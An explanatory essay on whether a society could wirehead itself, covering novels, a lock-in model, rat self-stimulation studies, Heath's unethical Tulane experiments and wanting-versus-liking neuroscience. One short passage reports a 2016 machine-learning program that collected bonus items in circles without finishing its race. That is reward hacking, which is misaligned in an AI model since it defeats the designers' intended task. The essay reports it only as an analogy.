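# Civilizational wireheading: could a society live on direct pleasure for good, and would that be a catastrophe?

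## What a wireheaded civilization would be

Wireheading means producing pleasure or satisfaction by acting directly on the brain system that generates it, without obtaining the things that system normally responds to, such as food. One way is to run a current through an electrode in the right part of the brain. A wireheaded civilization is a society in which nearly everyone wireheads nearly all the time and no longer pursues other goals. No such society has existed. Novelists have imagined one for most of a century, usually as a warning, and philosophers and a few researchers on global risks have since asked whether it could happen and how bad it would be.

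Olaf Stapledon, a British novelist and philosopher, gave one of the fullest descriptions of such a civilization in *Star Maker* (1937), where the inhabitants of another planet plan to retire to bed for life. A broadcasting authority sends experiences such as banquets, dancing and tropical beaches straight into their brains. Nurses feed and massage the first subscribers, but the planners intend to replace them with pipes that bring liquid food to the mouth, a sewage system, and an automatic regulator that draws on a communal drug supply to keep each person's blood in balance. A few technicians work a few hours a week. Anyone who wants to die can press a button for a painless death. Children, if anyone still wants them, grow outside the womb to a specification and then spend their lives in bed too.

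If plain bliss replaced the recorded beach, this would be a wireheaded civilization in the strict sense. The technicians and the pipes are its caretaker, meaning whatever person, group or machine keeps the population alive and stimulated. A refuser is a member who declines stimulation or gives it up. It is hard to see how children whom the authority had bred for listening would become refusers.

Wanting, the drive to obtain something, is different from liking, the pleasure of having it, and the brain produces the two by partly separate systems. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay on HedWeb, a website that campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, sketches one common account in which the chemical messenger dopamine drives wanting, while the brain's own opioids have more to do with liking. A population could therefore press its buttons all day out of craving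 and enjoy very little of it. According to The Conversation, some neuroscientists now suspect this was true of the rats in which James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect in the 1950s.

Hedonic tone is how good or bad an experience feels at a given moment. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of pleasure or displeasure while its cause stays the same, as when a pay rise stops pleasing after a few months. The hedonic set point is the level of tone a person tends to return to after good or bad luck. A wirehead tries to hold tone far above the set point, which is different from moving the set point itself, though people often treat the two as the same.

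### Four cases that share a name

Constant stimulation is the simplest case. Electricity, magnetic fields or drugs raise hedonic tone, and the pleasure need not be about anything. Whether users drop their other goals depends on the method and the dose. Someone who uses stimulation for an hour after work is wireheading but can still hold a job. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, worry about heavier use, in which people stop working, maintaining things, having children and even looking after their own health. That pattern meets the condition if nearly everyone falls into it. Alcohol and opiates have had a similar effect on part of many societies, but Turchin and Denkenberger grant that no addiction has yet been globally catastrophic.

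Simulated experience works differently, because it produces pleasure in nearly the ordinary way, but through things that aren't real. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined machines that supply the nerves with an artificial world and adjust it to whatever the user does, a technique he called phantomatics. The user can climb the Alps or collect a Nobel Prize. In the "peripheral" version, the machine controls only the facts that reach the brain, so two users may feel differently about the same mountain. Lem distinguished this from a "central" version that stimulates the pleasure centres directly, and only the central version is wireheading as defined here.

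A society of simulated mountaineers has ceased to pursue other goals only in a loose sense. It has abandoned its projects in the outside world, but its members can still plan, fail, and try again, which people receiving plain bliss have no reason to do. A 1975 philosophy paper described in The Conversation moves from stimulation to simulation. It begins with warehouses of people in cots under "pleasure helmets", then introduces a "super-pleasure helmet" that also simulates writing a symphony or meeting God, and the author could find no objection to this second helmet. Most of the argument's appeal comes from the change of helmet, because the simulation restores the activity that the plain helmet took away. Of the two best-known philosophical thought experiments on the subject, J. J. C. Smart's electrode operator is a case of stimulation and Robert Nozick's experience machine is a case of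 simulation.

People with a permanently raised set point for happiness would not need to lie in bed. HedWeb proposes rewriting the genome so that people live on "gradients" of well-being, with moods that rise and fall but stay well clear of misery. A failed experiment would still feel worse than a successful one, and the difference could guide what the scientist did next. HedWeb dismisses drugs and electrodes as "dirty and inelegant stopgaps". It also points out that drugs which boost dopamine tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding, and infers that a happier species would lead more varied lives. But HedWeb is an advocate for the project, and studies of drugged animals are weak support for a claim about a redesigned species. This society would not meet the definition of wireheaded, because its people would still respond to events and act on them. It would start to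 become wireheaded if the gradients flattened out, because someone to whom every outcome felt equally superb would have lost one large reason for preferring any of them.

Hedonium, or utilitronium, is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. It may contain no persons, and so no memories, no character, and nobody who could be asked how things were going. It pursues no goals, so it passes the test in a weak sense, but it never had any goals to give up. A civilization that turned itself into hedonium would have replaced itself with something else, and "society" seems the wrong word for it.

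Machine learning researchers also use "wireheading" for a program that collects its reward without doing the job its designers wanted. The Conversation's example is a 2016 program that skidded in endless circles picking up bonus items and never finished the race. The name is shared because such programs resemble the rats, but we can't infer from them how a human society would behave.

### Never left, or very hard to leave

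People who fear a wireheaded civilization usually fear that it would be permanent. That claim has two versions, one much stronger than the other.

Suppose a civilization is either active or wireheaded in any given year. An active civilization has a probability *p* of becoming wireheaded the next year, and a wireheaded one has a probability *q* of becoming active again. If *q* is zero, wireheading is an absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave. Even with a small *p*, the civilization will then almost certainly become wireheaded in the long run. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of staying active for *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 37% for a thousand years and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand.

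Lock-in is a weaker condition, in which some feature of the world becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. If *p* stays the same and *q* is 1 in 10,000, a wireheaded civilization stays that way for 10,000 years on average, which is longer than recorded history. It has about a 90% chance of staying wireheaded for the first thousand years without a break, but it does get out eventually. In the long run it spends *q*/(*p* + *q*) of its time active, which with these numbers is one year in eleven.

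Nobody living through a single century could tell the two situations apart, but over a million years they have almost nothing in common. They also call for different arguments. Claiming lock-in requires showing that exits are rare, while claiming absorption requires ruling out every exit, including those nobody has thought of. A long record of stability can't do that, because it is also compatible with a tiny but nonzero *q*.

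The model is crude because it holds *q* constant and leaves out death. A real *q* would change over time, perhaps falling as the inhabitants forgot how to do anything else, or rising as the machinery wore out. Extinction is an absorbing state, and a wireheaded population that starves has left the wireheaded state without ever becoming active again. The claim that a society would never recover is therefore separate from the claim that its wireheading would last forever, and the first could be true of a society that died out after eighty years.

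### Where the idea came from

The worry that comfort might trap a species is some seventy years older than the electrode. The British zoologist Ray Lankester put it in biological terms in an 1879 lecture, published as the book *Degeneration* (1880). His main examples were barnacles and sea squirts. Many sea squirts begin life as tadpole-like larvae with a tail and an eye inside the brain, then attach themselves to a rock by the head and lose the tail and the eye. Lankester also asked his audience to imagine that some hunting animals suddenly gained the ability to feed as green plants do. They would stop hunting and bask in the sun, and the organs they had used for hunting would shrink. He thought human beings might likewise throw away their reason and sink into "a contented life of material enjoyment accompanied by ignorance and superstition".

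This story describes how *q* could fall without any stimulation, since faculties that no one needs waste away. Lankester added that if every sea squirt had lost its tadpole stage long ago, zoologists would never have suspected that the animal had more complex ancestors. By the same reasoning, a degenerate civilization might keep no trace of what it had lost. But Lankester thought that a species able to study the causes of its own decline could avoid it.

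The barnacle appeared again between the wars, according to The Conversation, when the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane warned that the ancestors of barnacles had heads. The Conversation also cites Julian Huxley's comic verse about tapeworms for whom progress is a loss of brain. In *Brave New World* (1932), Julian's brother Aldous imagined a drug, soma, that gives euphoria with no hangover and keeps the population docile. But his citizens take it as a holiday from a life of work and shopping, so they are only part-time wireheads, and their rulers have goals of their own.

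Five years later Stapledon imagined continuous bliss, broadcast directly to the brain. Governments on his planet like the broadcasts because they make slums bearable and because a threat to close the studios can break a strike. The enthusiasts for "radio-bliss" campaign for world peace, knowing that a war would postpone their scheme. Their opponents, the militarists and the devout, stir up the war that wrecks the planet, with money from the arms makers. Life in bed never becomes more than an expensive luxury. The Conversation presents the story as one of collapse brought on by the skullcaps, which is nearly the reverse of the plot.

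In Herbert W. Franke's German novel *Der Orchideenkäfig* (The Orchid Cage), which the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Franke, Herbert W* dates to 1961, explorers reach a seemingly dead city on a distant planet and eventually learn that its builders are now in the care of machines. One speaker explains that threads feed the creatures calm, contentment and happiness. Asked whether they think, the speaker sees no reason why they should, since happiness comes only through feeling and everything else disturbs it. In The Conversation's reading, the machines have removed one organ after another as a possible source of pain, until only pleasure centres remain, which makes these creatures very close to hedonium. The literary scholar Hans Esselborn, in an epilogue excerpted in Art Meets Science's *"The Orchid Cage" at Springer*, attributes the arrangement's flaw to the machines, which have no foresight and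 can react to a danger only after it has struck.

Lem, who wrote three years after Franke, has also been misreported. The Conversation credits him with conjecturing that civilizations might become "encysted" in simulations of pleasure. Lem did write about encystment, but as a response to a glut of scientific information, in which a civilization builds an artificial world inside nature and goes on growing there, out of sight. He denied that entertainment machines would lead to encystment. He thought that if a whole planet plugged itself in for life, with automatic devices feeding the bodies, its civilization would last one generation. He described this as a pleasant kind of suicide and concluded that it would not happen.

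That argument has two weaknesses. First, showing that wireheading would be suicide for a society doesn't show that it is impossible, because ruinous things do happen. Second, the limit of one generation holds only if nobody raises children, and Stapledon had already imagined planners giving that job to machines 27 years earlier.

The idea of a wireheaded society had been in print for three decades before it had a name. The Conversation credits Larry Niven's detective story "The Organleggers" with coining "wirehead". The story appeared in *Galaxy* in January 1969, according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), and was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy".

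These writers left three questions open. The first is whether such a society would last. Lem gives it a single generation, while Stapledon imagines an endless succession of cots. The second is who would run it, and whether nurses, technicians or machines like Franke's could keep doing so. The third is whether it would be good. Nearly all the novelists thought it would not be, while HedWeb suggests that our disgust at the wirehead rat is a product of natural selection and no guide to value. If the novelists are right, it is still unclear whether this would be one bad future among many or an existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of most of the value that humanity's future could have had.

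## What direct stimulation has done to animals and patients

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, tried to place an electrode in the part of a rat's midbrain that controls sleep, but missed. According to a 1956 article by Olds, excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the rat was loose in a large box and got a mild pulse of current to the brain whenever it wandered into one corner, and it kept going back. The researchers took this for curiosity until the second day, when they found they could steer the rat to a different corner within five minutes by giving it a pulse for every step in the right direction. After withholding food for 24 hours, they put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms and a pulse available halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point, stopped there every time, and never reached the food.

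Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954) reports the next step, an experiment in which rats controlled the current themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. A rat had three hours with a large lever that sent current to its electrode, then half an hour with the lever disconnected. Olds and Milner scored the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. They counted a site as rewarding if the rat pressed more when the lever was connected, and as punishing if it pressed less. They found sites of both kinds and many that made no difference. The septal area, in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, gave the strongest effects.

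The first rat in the lever box took a few minutes to learn to press for brain stimulation, then pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One free pulse was enough to start it pressing again. That it fell asleep so soon is some evidence against picturing these animals as frantic addicts.

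### How strong the pull is

Olds went on to map the effect across the brain. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes one early survey in which 36 of 76 electrodes were rewarding and 11 were punishing. Rats that received no current pressed the pedal about 25 times in their first hour, because they stepped on it when they looked out of the only opening in the box. With current, the rate depended heavily on where the electrode was placed.

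| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| No current, after the first hour | about 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just ahead of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

Differences in how fast rats pressed don't necessarily reflect differences in pleasure. A pulse excites the cells within a certain distance of the electrode's tip, and Olds inferred that the rate depends on how many of those are reward cells. In one thin band of tissue, rats reached their full rate at 10 microamperes and pressed no faster at 150. The apparatus also cut each pulse off after half a second, so a rat that wanted a steady supply had to keep pressing whether the pleasure was intense or mild.

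Olds worried that the pressing might be a compulsion brought on by the small box, so he made hungry rats run a maze for the current. Over four days, their time on the first run of the day fell from more than 100 seconds to about 50, then 30, then 12. They had not yet felt any current that day, so they must have remembered the reward and gone looking for it. In another test, a rat got three pulses at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. The shock to its feet grew until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than rats running for food after a day without eating. Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a 24-hour hunger.

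### Whether the rats starve

In his long sessions, Olds left rats with the lever for a day or two, and those with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed it for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, over 50,000 presses in all, then slept and resumed at the same rate. These sessions measured endurance and were too short for a rat to starve, so they don't show that rats press the lever until they die of hunger, as the popular version of the story has it. *Wireheading* (Taylor, 2012), a student essay mostly in favour of the technology, repeats that version.

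Rats with electrodes further forward behaved quite differently. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Olds called this genuine satiation. Even rats with a strong appetite for the current could eventually have enough of it, depending on where the electrode was placed.

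The starvation result comes from later work, chiefly *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965). In experiments of this type, rats can get food and stimulation only during the same limited period each day, so stimulation takes time away from eating. Some rats chose stimulation to the point of starvation. The finding is real and alarming, but it is narrower than the legend, because a rat that could eat during the rest of the day would face a much easier choice.

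With drugs, the animals needed no such restriction. In 1976 Johanson and colleagues published a study of monkeys with unlimited access to intravenous stimulants, and monkeys given such access will dose themselves to the point of severe weight loss and death. But stimulants suppress appetite and, unlike an electrode, are poisonous in quantity, so it isn't clear how much of this was preference and how much was pharmacology. The safest conclusion is that animals can choose artificial reward over food even when they badly need food, and that whether this kills them depends on how they are fed. Stapledon's planners removed that choice by feeding their subscribers through pipes to the mouth.

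### Heath's patients

Most of what is known about pleasure electrodes in people comes from one hospital programme, which is a bad source in nearly every way. It was led by Robert Heath, the psychiatrist who founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans. According to Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, the work began in 1950, lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients. Heath's group started with schizophrenia and moved on to other conditions. For almost twenty years the press and the profession had little but praise for the programme. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, and Heath left the electrodes in for days at first and later for years.

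Some patients plainly enjoyed the stimulation. When Heath stimulated the septal area of a severely depressed woman, she asked what in the hell he was doing and told him he must be hitting "some goody place". Other cases are harder to interpret. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who controlled their own stimulation and reported what it felt like. Their reports showed that they would press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Researchers could not have learned this from a rat, and would have taken its pressing as evidence of reward.

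In the same year, Heath's group published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight parts of his brain. He had a lever and a button, and the researchers kept changing which electrodes these controlled. They described him as "clearly nonnormal" and did not record that he had agreed to take part or understood the purpose. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, treat this as an obvious case of mind control, by which they mean using brain stimulation to deliberately change someone's behaviour without their consent.

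The most notorious of the Tulane patients is the man Heath called B-19. He was 24, with a history of epilepsy, depression and drug use, and was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. He was gay, and Heath wanted to test whether pleasurable stimulation could make him heterosexual. For limited periods, Heath gave him a device with buttons that stimulated different regions of his brain. B-19 chose the septal area. He stimulated it 1,200 times in one three-hour session, about once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever Heath took the device away. Heath then showed him a heterosexual pornographic film, and later paid a 21-year-old prostitute $50 to have sex with him in a curtained room while the researchers recorded his brain waves and stimulated him through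 the wires.

The experiment was indefensible. B-19 was in custody and had a long psychiatric history, so he was in a poor position to refuse a psychiatrist. The purpose was to remove his homosexuality, which was not an illness, and he had said he found the idea of sex with women repugnant. The experiment was also poor science. Heath said that the change lasted and that B-19 had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but a later review cast doubt on this. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into the data. The counts of button presses are probably more trustworthy than the other results, since they leave less room for interpretation. But even those have changed in retelling. Taylor describes a depressed man at Tulane pressing 1,500 times an hour, which looks like B-19's total for a whole session.

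In a case from outside Tulane, the researchers controlled the current, and the patient's behavior is in some ways better evidence of pleasure than pressing a button. José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, and his colleagues stimulated the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in each half of the brain, in a man with epilepsy who was reserved and worried about his health. Within 30 seconds he was talking more than twice as much as before. He went on to make jokes and sing loudly in a flamenco style, tapping along with his right hand. The euphoria lasted about ten minutes, came back in each of three sessions, and never appeared when the researchers stimulated other areas. Koivuniemi and Otto point out that by the later sessions Delgado's team knew what the current would do and had no record of the man's consent to it.

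### The woman who asked for help

The case that comes closest to individual wireheading began as a treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her right thalamus, a brain region that relays sensory signals. She soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran the device continuously at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full power. She became aroused, but the bursts never brought her to orgasm.

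Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length. At the worst point, the patient stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She tampered with the device to increase the current, and she developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She continued despite several episodes of disturbed heart rhythm. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and was almost completely inactive.

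Tests showed that stimulation affected the patient's body and mind as well as giving her pleasure, so her life was not just an ordinary one with a lot of pleasure added. With the current on, her left side weakened and lost sensation. Her verbal abilities got worse and her spatial abilities improved. Her level of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose. Brain scans showed increased metabolism in both hemispheres, although the electrode was only on the right.

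Her asking for help is the most telling detail, because it suggests that she could see what was happening and wanted it to stop, but couldn't stop it herself. If she had been in bliss, we would expect her to defend the habit, at least while the current was on. Her behaviour looks more like that of someone always close to satisfaction but never reaching it. But she did describe the sensations as pleasurable, and people can enjoy something and still want to be rid of it, as many smokers do. Taylor adds that the woman had a history of addiction, which may have made her more vulnerable than most.

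Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his stimulator off and on gave him a morphine-like feeling, and who grew fond of it. The switching brought on the pleasure, which is a hint that a change in stimulation may sometimes matter more than its level.

### Wanting without liking

Rats can't describe their feelings, so Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues used facial expressions as a sign of pleasure separate from the pressing. Newborn babies, apes and rats all lick their lips when they taste sugar, and rats gape and shake their heads at bitter tastes. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, argue that these expressions are more than reflexes. The reaction to a given taste changes with the animal's hunger and with what it has learned to avoid, as human enjoyment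 of food does.

With this measure, researchers could test whether dopamine produces pleasure, as nearly everyone had assumed. They blocked dopamine with drugs, and in other experiments destroyed the main dopamine pathway into the brain's reward regions. The animals lost much of their drive to seek food, but when sugar reached their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an online essay summarizing this research, describes mice with raised dopamine that worked harder for sweet food but showed no extra pleasure when they got it. It also reports that chocolate milk tastes as good to people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, as it does to other people.

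Opioids gave a different result, but only in certain places. Peciña and Berridge injected a drug that mimics the brain's own opioids into many points in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a reward region deep in the forebrain. The review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that the drug tripled the rats' lip-licking at sugar in a "hot spot" of about one cubic millimetre, reduced it in a "cold spot" further back, and did not change their expressions elsewhere in the area. Yet the rats ate between two and eight times as much as usual at every point tested. Rats given the drug in the cold spot were therefore eating at least twice their normal amount while apparently enjoying sweetness less, a clear separation of wanting from liking.

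Researchers have since found hot spots in several other regions. The most recent, reported in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, is in a structure involved in smell. All the hot spots are small. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* contrasts this fragile network for liking with the large and robust system for wanting, and suggests that the difference may explain why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

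Olds had assumed that his rats pressed because the current felt good. The review *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle* describes the view that replaced this one, that stimulating the hypothalamus creates a strong urge to act without necessarily creating pleasure. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* goes further and lists electrical brain stimulation among the things that turn out not to cause pleasure at all. If each pulse only made the rat crave the next, that would explain why the first rat gave up so quickly once the pulses stopped. But the rats that ran straight through the maze each morning clearly had some lasting memory of a reward.

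The newer view also has weak points. Lip-licking measures the enjoyment of tastes, and no one knows what expression, if any, a rat would make for a pleasure that isn't about anything. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that brain scans show food, sex, music and drugs activating much the same regions, so results for sugar may hold for other pleasures. But they concede that the scans can't show which regions cause the pleasure and which merely respond to it. They also distinguish the visible reaction from the conscious feeling, since people can show one without the other. If so, the lack of a visible reaction is only moderate evidence that the feeling is absent.

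The depressed woman, B-19 and the man who sang all seemed to feel good, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that electrodes never give pleasure. Heath's unreliability explains some of these reports, but not the one about Delgado's patient. Most likely, some electrodes produced real pleasure, some produced craving, and many produced a mixture that neither the patient nor the doctor could easily separate. We can't be confident that the rats were miserable, but the evidence falls well short of showing that they were blissful.

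The obvious way to choose a brain site for a wireheaded civilization is to see which sites people press a button to stimulate, but that method selects for craving. To produce pleasure, a designer would have to target the hot spots. Olds estimated that his electrodes fired cells out to at least half a millimetre from the tip, so the affected region was about as wide as a rat's hot spot. But current excites any cells in range, while Peciña and Berridge's drug acted only on cells with the right receptors. Their drug increased enjoyment of sugar already in the mouth, which leaves open whether a hot spot can produce intense pleasure with nothing there to enjoy. Rats come to prefer places where they have had opioids injected into a hot spot, which suggests that the injection is rewarding in itself, but this preference again measures what the animal seeks out, which may not be what it enjoys.

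### Electrodes and ultrasound today

Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant an electrode and connect it to a programmable stimulator, is now an ordinary treatment for some movement disorders, such as essential tremor. It can still cause pleasure as a side effect, and surgeons sometimes use that pleasure as a guide. Because they can't predict exactly what an electrode will do in a given brain, they often keep the patient awake, and in some operations they watch for a reflexive smile to judge the effect of the current. Specially trained neurologists adjust the settings over the following months. Unlike Portenoy's patient, most people with these implants don't spend their days operating the stimulator.

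Depression is the use most relevant to wireheading, and the results have disappointed anyone who expected stimulation to switch on happiness. In the best-known controlled trial (Holtzheimer et al., 2017), 90 people with severe depression had electrodes implanted near the subcallosal cingulate. For six months, some received stimulation and the rest did not, and the patients did not know which group they were in. About 20% of the stimulated group improved substantially, against 17% of the others. Roughly half had improved after two years of stimulation, but by then there was no comparison group. Even if the long-term benefit is real, it is a slow recovery from illness, very different from what happens when rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains.

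Euphoria does occur when the electrode is in a reward region. In 2012 Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins discussed a patient with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens who felt much happier at higher voltages during testing. He later asked his doctor to turn the device up a little so that he could go home happier, and the doctor declined. Unlike the woman with the ulcerated finger, he made his request calmly and could discuss it. The case also suggests that some patients want wireheading even when their illness is under control, and that the main obstacle for now is that their doctors disagree with them about what the device is for.

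Stimulating the same region can also make people want less. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man who received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens for an anxiety disorder. His anxiety didn't improve, but his alcohol dependence went into marked remission. Focused ultrasound can change activity deep in the brain without surgery. In 2025, Rezai and colleagues reported that cravings fell in eight people with severe opioid addiction after ultrasound treatment aimed at the nucleus accumbens. The result is preliminary because the study had only eight participants and no sham treatment. If it holds up, focused ultrasound might first be widely used to treat addiction, though the same technology could one day make wireheading as easy as putting on a helmet.

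### From one patient to a population

It is hard to generalize from these cases to a whole society. They show that a person can stimulate herself all day, neglect her health and family, know that she is doing it, and fail to stop, but they don't show how common this would be. Heath told two journalists that people don't stimulate themselves constantly as long as they are feeling good, and that only the depressed respond strongly. Taylor concludes from this that most healthy people would settle for a moderate dose and get on with their lives. But Heath's patients were ill, many of them gravely, so he had hardly any healthy people to base the remark on. The share of compulsive users in a normal population could be 1% or 90%, and no experiment so far rules out either.

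*Neurorights in History* quotes Valenstein's 1973 review of the evidence, which called it a "very remote possibility" that anyone could use brain stimulation to control individuals or groups. The need to tune each implant to each brain still supports him, because wireheading a million people with electrodes would take a million operations and a great deal of careful adjustment. But even a crude electrode, implanted only to relieve pain, took over one woman's life. Devices designed for wireheading might well be more compelling, and they might also be better at giving pleasure instead of craving. The existing evidence doesn't show which of these effects would increase faster.

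These cases also don't show what would happen in a wireheaded civilization, where everyone would have a stimulator and nobody would be left outside to intervene. Every rat had an experimenter to switch off the current, and a doctor took B-19's device away over his protests. Portenoy's patient, in her clearer moments, could turn to relatives who had no stimulators themselves, but even that safeguard worked poorly, because they gave the device back each time she demanded it.

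## Whether intense pleasure can be kept constant

A wireheaded civilization would need pleasure that lasts, and most ordinary pleasures fade. Whether artificial pleasure would fade too depends on why brains adapt to pleasure and which part of that process a device changes.

Natural selection favours animals that survive and breed, whether or not they enjoy it. An animal that stayed delighted with the first berry bush it found would have little reason to look for a second. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) considers a more extreme creature that finds every state infinitely rewarding. It wouldn't live long, because it would find falling off a cliff or being eaten as rewarding as anything else.

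Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan tested a milder version of this argument in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), using simulated agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each agent searched a 7-by-7 grid for food, which moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. The standard agent's only reward was the food, worth one point for each step spent on it. A second agent's reward was the difference between what it got and what it had learned to expect, so a familiar food site became steadily less rewarding. A third compared what it got with a fixed aspiration level, and a fourth made both comparisons. Over 5,000 steps, the standard agent collected 840 points on average, the second 1,483, the third 2,669 and the fourth 2,846.

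The standard agent did badly because it valued the old food site so highly that it kept going back after the food had gone. For the agents with an aspiration level, the site soon fell short of that level, so they looked elsewhere. If an agent's happiness is the reward it registers, the better foragers were also less happy. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which an agent that tracks its own pain-like state performs well while its measured well-being is negative. But Dubey and colleagues searched for the settings that made each agent collect the most food, so their simulations show how adaptation could be useful but not that it evolved for that reason.

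### Pleasure as a prediction error

The simplest model of fading pleasure has two quantities. Let *r* be the reward a person gets at each step, and *V* the reward they have learned to expect. After each step, *V* moves a fraction *α* of the way towards *r*:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

The difference *r* − *V* is the reward prediction error. Suppose for now that it is also the amount of pleasure the person feels. With a constant reward of 10, *α* at 0.1 and *V* starting at 0, pleasure begins at 10, falls to about 3.5 after 10 steps and to 0.05 after 50. Pleasure falls because the person comes to expect the reward.

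Taking the reward away makes things worse. If *r* drops to 0 once *V* has reached 10, pleasure drops to −10 and recovers at the same slow rate, and the total misery equals the total earlier enjoyment. This is because *V* changes by *α* times the pleasure at each step, so the average pleasure over *T* steps equals the total change in *V* divided by *αT*. Over a long life that average goes to zero unless *V* keeps climbing. To feel a steady 10, the person would need a reward of 10, then 11, then 12, reaching 60 after 50 steps, much like an escalating drug habit.

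Researchers disagree about whether pleasure is prediction error, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, equate pleasure with the reward itself and use "happiness" for the prediction error. They prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, yet it could still be getting plenty of pleasure. Similarly, Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, points out that someone who buys a soda from a machine and gets exactly the one they expected has a prediction error of zero but still enjoys the soda.

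The best-known evidence for a link comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They had 26 people in a brain scanner choose 150 times between a sure sum of money and a gamble, and rate their happiness after every two or three choices. On average, the players' money grew from £20 to £28.51 while their happiness went from 60 to 54 out of 100, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Recent prediction errors did affect happiness, but the effect faded fast. For a typical player, £1 won five choices earlier had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now. A phone version with 18,420 players gave the same pattern, and FORRT's page on the paper, in an atlas of replications, lists a successful preregistered replication from 2021.

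Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, rather than how well they are going. But their equation adds three sums to a baseline, with older events counting for less: sure payments, the average values of the chosen gambles, and prediction errors. All three had positive weights. Taken literally, the equation implies that someone who got the same sure payment at every choice would stay above baseline for as long as the payments continued. If happiness depended only on whether things went better than expected, it would return to baseline once the person came to expect the payments. They do expect people to adapt to a lasting change in rewards, but their game didn't include one.

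Daswani and Leike reanalysed the phone data and could hardly distinguish between the theories. The average correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56 when the prediction used prediction errors, 0.59 when it used accumulated reward alone, and 0.60 when it used the original study's equation. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so reward and prediction error were nearly equal.

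Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the size of a reward from its probability. They found that players' happiness followed errors about the probability, which the players needed to learn, and not reward prediction errors. If that is right, a guaranteed stream of reward would stop making people happy because they would have nothing left to learn from it. However, *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points to perception experiments in which people feel good when their predictions come true. All of these findings involve small sums of money or simple images, so they may not apply to stimulating the brain with an electrode.

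### A device that writes the error itself

Dopamine cells fire when a reward is better than expected and stop responding to it once the animal has learned to predict it. A drug or an electrode might act on this error signal directly, without supplying any reward. Redish proposed in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) that cocaine does this. He assumed that the drug adds a dopamine surge that learning cannot cancel. In his equation, the error never falls below the size of that surge, so every dose counts as better than expected.

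In the simple model, this means fixing the error at 10. Because *V* rises by *α* times the error, it increases by 1 at every step indefinitely.

| Step | Constant reward of 10: error | Constant reward of 10: learned value *V* | Error fixed at 10: error | Error fixed at 10: learned value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 9.95 | 10 | 50 |
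| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

Redish says the error isn't pleasure and *V* is closer to wanting than to liking. On his reading, someone attached to such a device would want it more and more, whatever it felt like. Even if the error felt good, the craving would keep growing while the feeling stayed the same.

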